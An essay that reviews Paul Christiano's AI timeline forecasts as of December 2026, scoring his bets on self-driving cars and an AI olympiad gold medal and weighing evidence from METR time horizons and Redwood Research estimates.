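Patel argued for shorter timelines by citing Amodei, who had told him that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated human to someone who talked to it for an hour. Patel said that a system that really was human-level would surely follow soon afterward, and a superhuman one soon after that. He asked why Christiano didn't accept the view that a bigger "blob" of computation reliably gives a smarter model.

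Christiano accepted that a bigger model would be smarter, and said it would be really weird if it weren't. But the argument doesn't establish a scale at which success becomes even 50% likely. He suspected that he and Amodei really differed in how they spread their probabilities over time. Amodei's might be concentrated around a particular year, while his own were spread more evenly, and he might even give a higher chance than Amodei of something really crazy in the next 12 months.

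Amodei's remarks support Christiano on the main point. In the August interview with Patel, he said that training loss was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that specific abilities were very hard to predict. He said a model that passed for an educated person in conversation might still be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. To speed up research, it would have to help the thousand best experts, not just outperform the average person. He added that customers took time to fit models into their work, an obstacle much like the deployment work Christiano described.

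The two men disagreed more about what would follow. Amodei suspected that the thresholds, including AI taking over research and matching the average person's economic output, would come within a few years of one another. He didn't expect scaling to fail, but he thought it could, for example if a model learned mostly to predict common words and missed the rare ones that matter for difficult programming. Christiano gave such problems enough weight to stay near even odds. In another interview with Patel about three years later, Amodei said the underlying technology had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two.

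## How do the forecasts look in December 2026?

Nobody can score Christiano's main forecasts yet, because their dates fall between October 2028 and 2040. Human labor is not obsolete in December 2026, but his 2018 forecast runs until October 2028, and it gave an 85% chance that human labor would still not be obsolete then.

Even after the dates pass, a single outcome will be weak evidence about whether Christiano chose good probabilities. Suppose someone else gave 5% where he gave 15%. If human labor isn't obsolete by October 2028, that person will have given 95% to what happened and Christiano 85%, a ratio of only about 1.1. If human labor is obsolete by then, Christiano will have given what happened three times the probability that the other person did.

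Some of Christiano's smaller forecasts have already reached their target dates. They concern self-driving cars, a mathematics contest and what AI would be able to do by late 2026.

### Self-driving cars

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50% to 60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. He lost the bet. The first service that might have met the terms opened in Phoenix in 2022, and in July 2023 he thought 10 cities were still at least a couple of years away.

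Christiano made the bets to test the general principle that seven years is a long time and people are too confident when they extrapolate from a technology's current limitations. He later thought the evidence available in 2016 justified a forecast of 30% to 40%. He also thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because by 2023 the technology and the rules were mature enough for the exact date to depend on accidents such as the pandemic. A forecaster who said 30% would have assigned 70% to the actual outcome, compared with Christiano's 40%, so the loss favors the lower forecast by a factor of 1.75. Counting all dozen bets adds little evidence, because they were about much the same event.

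One of the most important lessons, he thought, was that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than academic benchmarks suggest. He expected this to hold throughout machine learning. But he rejected the idea that unreliability would hold back every use of AI as much as it had held back driving. A driver makes many snap judgments in a row with no chance to check them, whereas a software engineer can write tests and reconsider. He trusted skeptical expectations somewhat more than before, though he called the effect small and thought he had erred about equally often in both directions over seven years of AI predictions.

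When a commenter asked whether he would take the same bet for July 2028, Christiano said yes. His median was 2.5 years, or January 2026, for 10 of the 50 largest US cities to have self-driving cars that any member of the public could hail. Some of the original bets also required the service to cover more than half of the commutes in a city, for which he gave 3.5 years, or January 2027. He had raised both numbers from 2 and 2.5 years within a minute of posting them, and told readers to take that as a sign of how stable they were.

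Both dates were medians, so he thought each condition was about as likely to be met after its date as before it. Missing either date by a year would be only weak evidence against his forecasts.

### A gold medal at the mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days, each worth seven points. Christiano, who had competed in 2008, argued with Yudkowsky in November 2021 about when an AI could win a gold medal there. He published the terms of their bet in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold under the usual time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a separate 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which by his definition was usually the sixth.

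Christiano and Yudkowsky staked reputation instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano had at first suggested that observers use the result to reweight the two men's opinions, but he withdrew this because neither had thought about the question carefully.

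In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced large language models that scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both models solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, and that the olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. According to OpenAI's announcement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), the company had three former medalists grade its model's proofs.

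Before the contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the result in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to exist before the contest, keep to four and a half hours a day and solve enough problems completely, with no partial credit. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. According to a later comment on his 2022 post, the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming." Yudkowsky therefore won on the gold medal, while the event to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen.

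The medal was partly due to luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below, and Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30 in a national contest that year. Epoch AI still thought the models had become more reliable, because they had one chance to submit each proof and made no logical errors in any of the five.

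Christiano's main worry was that a traditional theorem prover, rather than a language model, would win gold in a year when the problems happened to suit machines. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems that need a fresh idea. The sixth problem in 2025 was one of these, and neither company's system solved it.

Christiano's February 2022 post also gives an AI timeline, saying that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to 40%. Assuming a constant yearly chance within each decade, his 2018 forecast carried forward to that month implies about a 34% chance that human labor would be obsolete by 2040, which would probably happen later than transformative AI. By October 2023, almost two years before the gold medal, he gave a 40% chance of reaching the Dyson-sphere stage by 2040, which should also come later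 than transformative AI. Either his view changed a lot between early 2022 and early 2023, or the numbers he mentioned in passing could easily vary by 10 or 15 points.

For the same reason, one can't estimate his current view by adding the promised 15 points to his 2023 forecasts. He had also said the change would be "somewhat more limited" if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

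### "Basically the smarts" by October 2026

In October 2023 Christiano told Patel that there was an even chance of AI having "basically the smarts" for human jobs within three years. That period ended in October 2026, but he hadn't defined the phrase. Earlier in the conversation he had given the same odds to a scaled-up model being better than a human "in all the relevant things." The forecast looks doubtful if those words are read strictly. Epoch AI examined the 2025 olympiad proofs and found that, in the easiest problem, Google's and OpenAI's models had needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that a human solution covers in one sentence. Epoch thought this was probably because the models lacked anything like human spatial intuition. The proofs date from more than a year before the deadline, so they don't show whether the forecast came true.

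On a looser reading, the models only need to be clever enough that intelligence is no longer the main thing keeping them out of jobs. The best case that they already are comes from software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from 2026, describes AI completing very large programming projects when the result is easy to test and the project doesn't need many new ideas. One of Christiano's reasons for giving only 15% by 2030 no longer holds, namely that there was hardly any proof, even in principle, of AI doing very useful cognitive work.

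Such projects suit AI unusually well, though, because tests can show whether the program works. The olympiad was harder to check, since the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which no program can reliably verify. Epoch AI thought their success there was relevant well beyond mathematics, at least where the reasoning isn't too hard. Yet the Redwood Research post put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit less than 30%. Someone who thought models were already intelligent enough for every part of that work would probably give a higher number, since AI companies have strong reasons to deploy their own systems quickly. The loose version of Christiano's forecast therefore looks true for work that is easy to check and doubtful for other work.

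### The "GPT-6" remark

Christiano's even odds on heavy deployment work were for a system he called "GPT-6," following Patel, who had imagined two more generations after GPT-4. Patel reasoned that a model with 10 times the parameters also needs about 10 times the data, so each generation takes 100 times the computation of the last, and two generations take 10,000 times. Christiano allowed for better algorithms and settled on 100,000 times GPT-4's effective training compute. OpenAI released a product called GPT-6 in 2026, but the name alone isn't evidence that it reached that scale. Reaching it by December 2026 would have required effective training compute to grow more than twentyfold every year since GPT-4 came out.

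We therefore can't judge whether the forecast was right without knowing how much effective compute the newest models used. Some evidence suggests that models in 2026 were not yet drop-in replacements for people. In an essay listed by the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that a fourfold rise in productivity among Anthropic's employees would be reason to shorten timelines radically, if the company's Mythos model had really caused it. A system that could do any computer job should raise output per employee by much more than that, so a fourfold rise would hardly be surprising if such a system existed. But this evidence doesn't show whether the models still lack abilities the jobs require or have just been deployed slowly.

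Christiano's 15% chance of reaching the Dyson-sphere stage by 2030 depended on AI doing human jobs by about 2026 or 2027, so AI would have to start doing them within about a year to stay on that schedule. Redwood Research's estimate implies a more than 70% chance that even AI research will still need people at the end of 2028.

### Is there now a trend to extrapolate?

Christiano had hoped that a trend in the work AI systems do would eventually narrow his error bars. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since produced something close to this by measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need.

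A time horizon is better than an impression because it compares models with human work on one scale, but it is not the trend in economic value that Christiano proposed. The tasks come from a test, and a worker who failed half of them would not keep most jobs. The result also depends heavily on the type of task. A mathematician quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* put METR's trend at roughly an hour and a half in mid-2025. Redwood Research expected horizons of "years to decades" by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are fairly difficult but easy to check. A working year is about 2,000 hours, more than a thousand times as long as an hour and a half, but no one would claim that AI had become a thousand times more useful to the average employer in 18 months.

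Long software projects provide some evidence about Christiano's worry that training costs might rise in proportion to the length of a task. 80,000 Hours lists an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about sixfold in 18 months. If costs were proportional, better algorithms would have had to supply the remaining factor of about 200. Costs probably rise more slowly than that, at least for programming, where tests provide feedback long before the project ends. A month spent learning how an office works offers much less feedback, so the worry may still be justified there.

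Forecasters disagreed about the same point when they wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, told Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, and mainly needed training on those. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved somewhat later. In 2026, Redwood Research's author raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to roughly 30%, but called these guesses unstable. Measured time horizons have given forecasters better evidence, but they haven't produced the narrow range of dates that Christiano hoped a good trend would allow.

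### What Christiano has forecast since 2023

Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Since October 2023, he doesn't appear to have published a new probability for transformative AI, the Dyson-sphere stage or the obsolescence of human labor.

His comment on the olympiad market is the closest thing to an update. Writing before the July 2025 results, he said that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He said he had also overestimated the difficulty of problems in a field he knew well, which had lowered his 8% forecast, but he thought the fast progress mattered more. He had first guessed that gold was far more than five years away, then raised his probability within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He thought a wish to stay consistent had kept him from raising it further. He was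 commenting only on mathematics and gave no new date.
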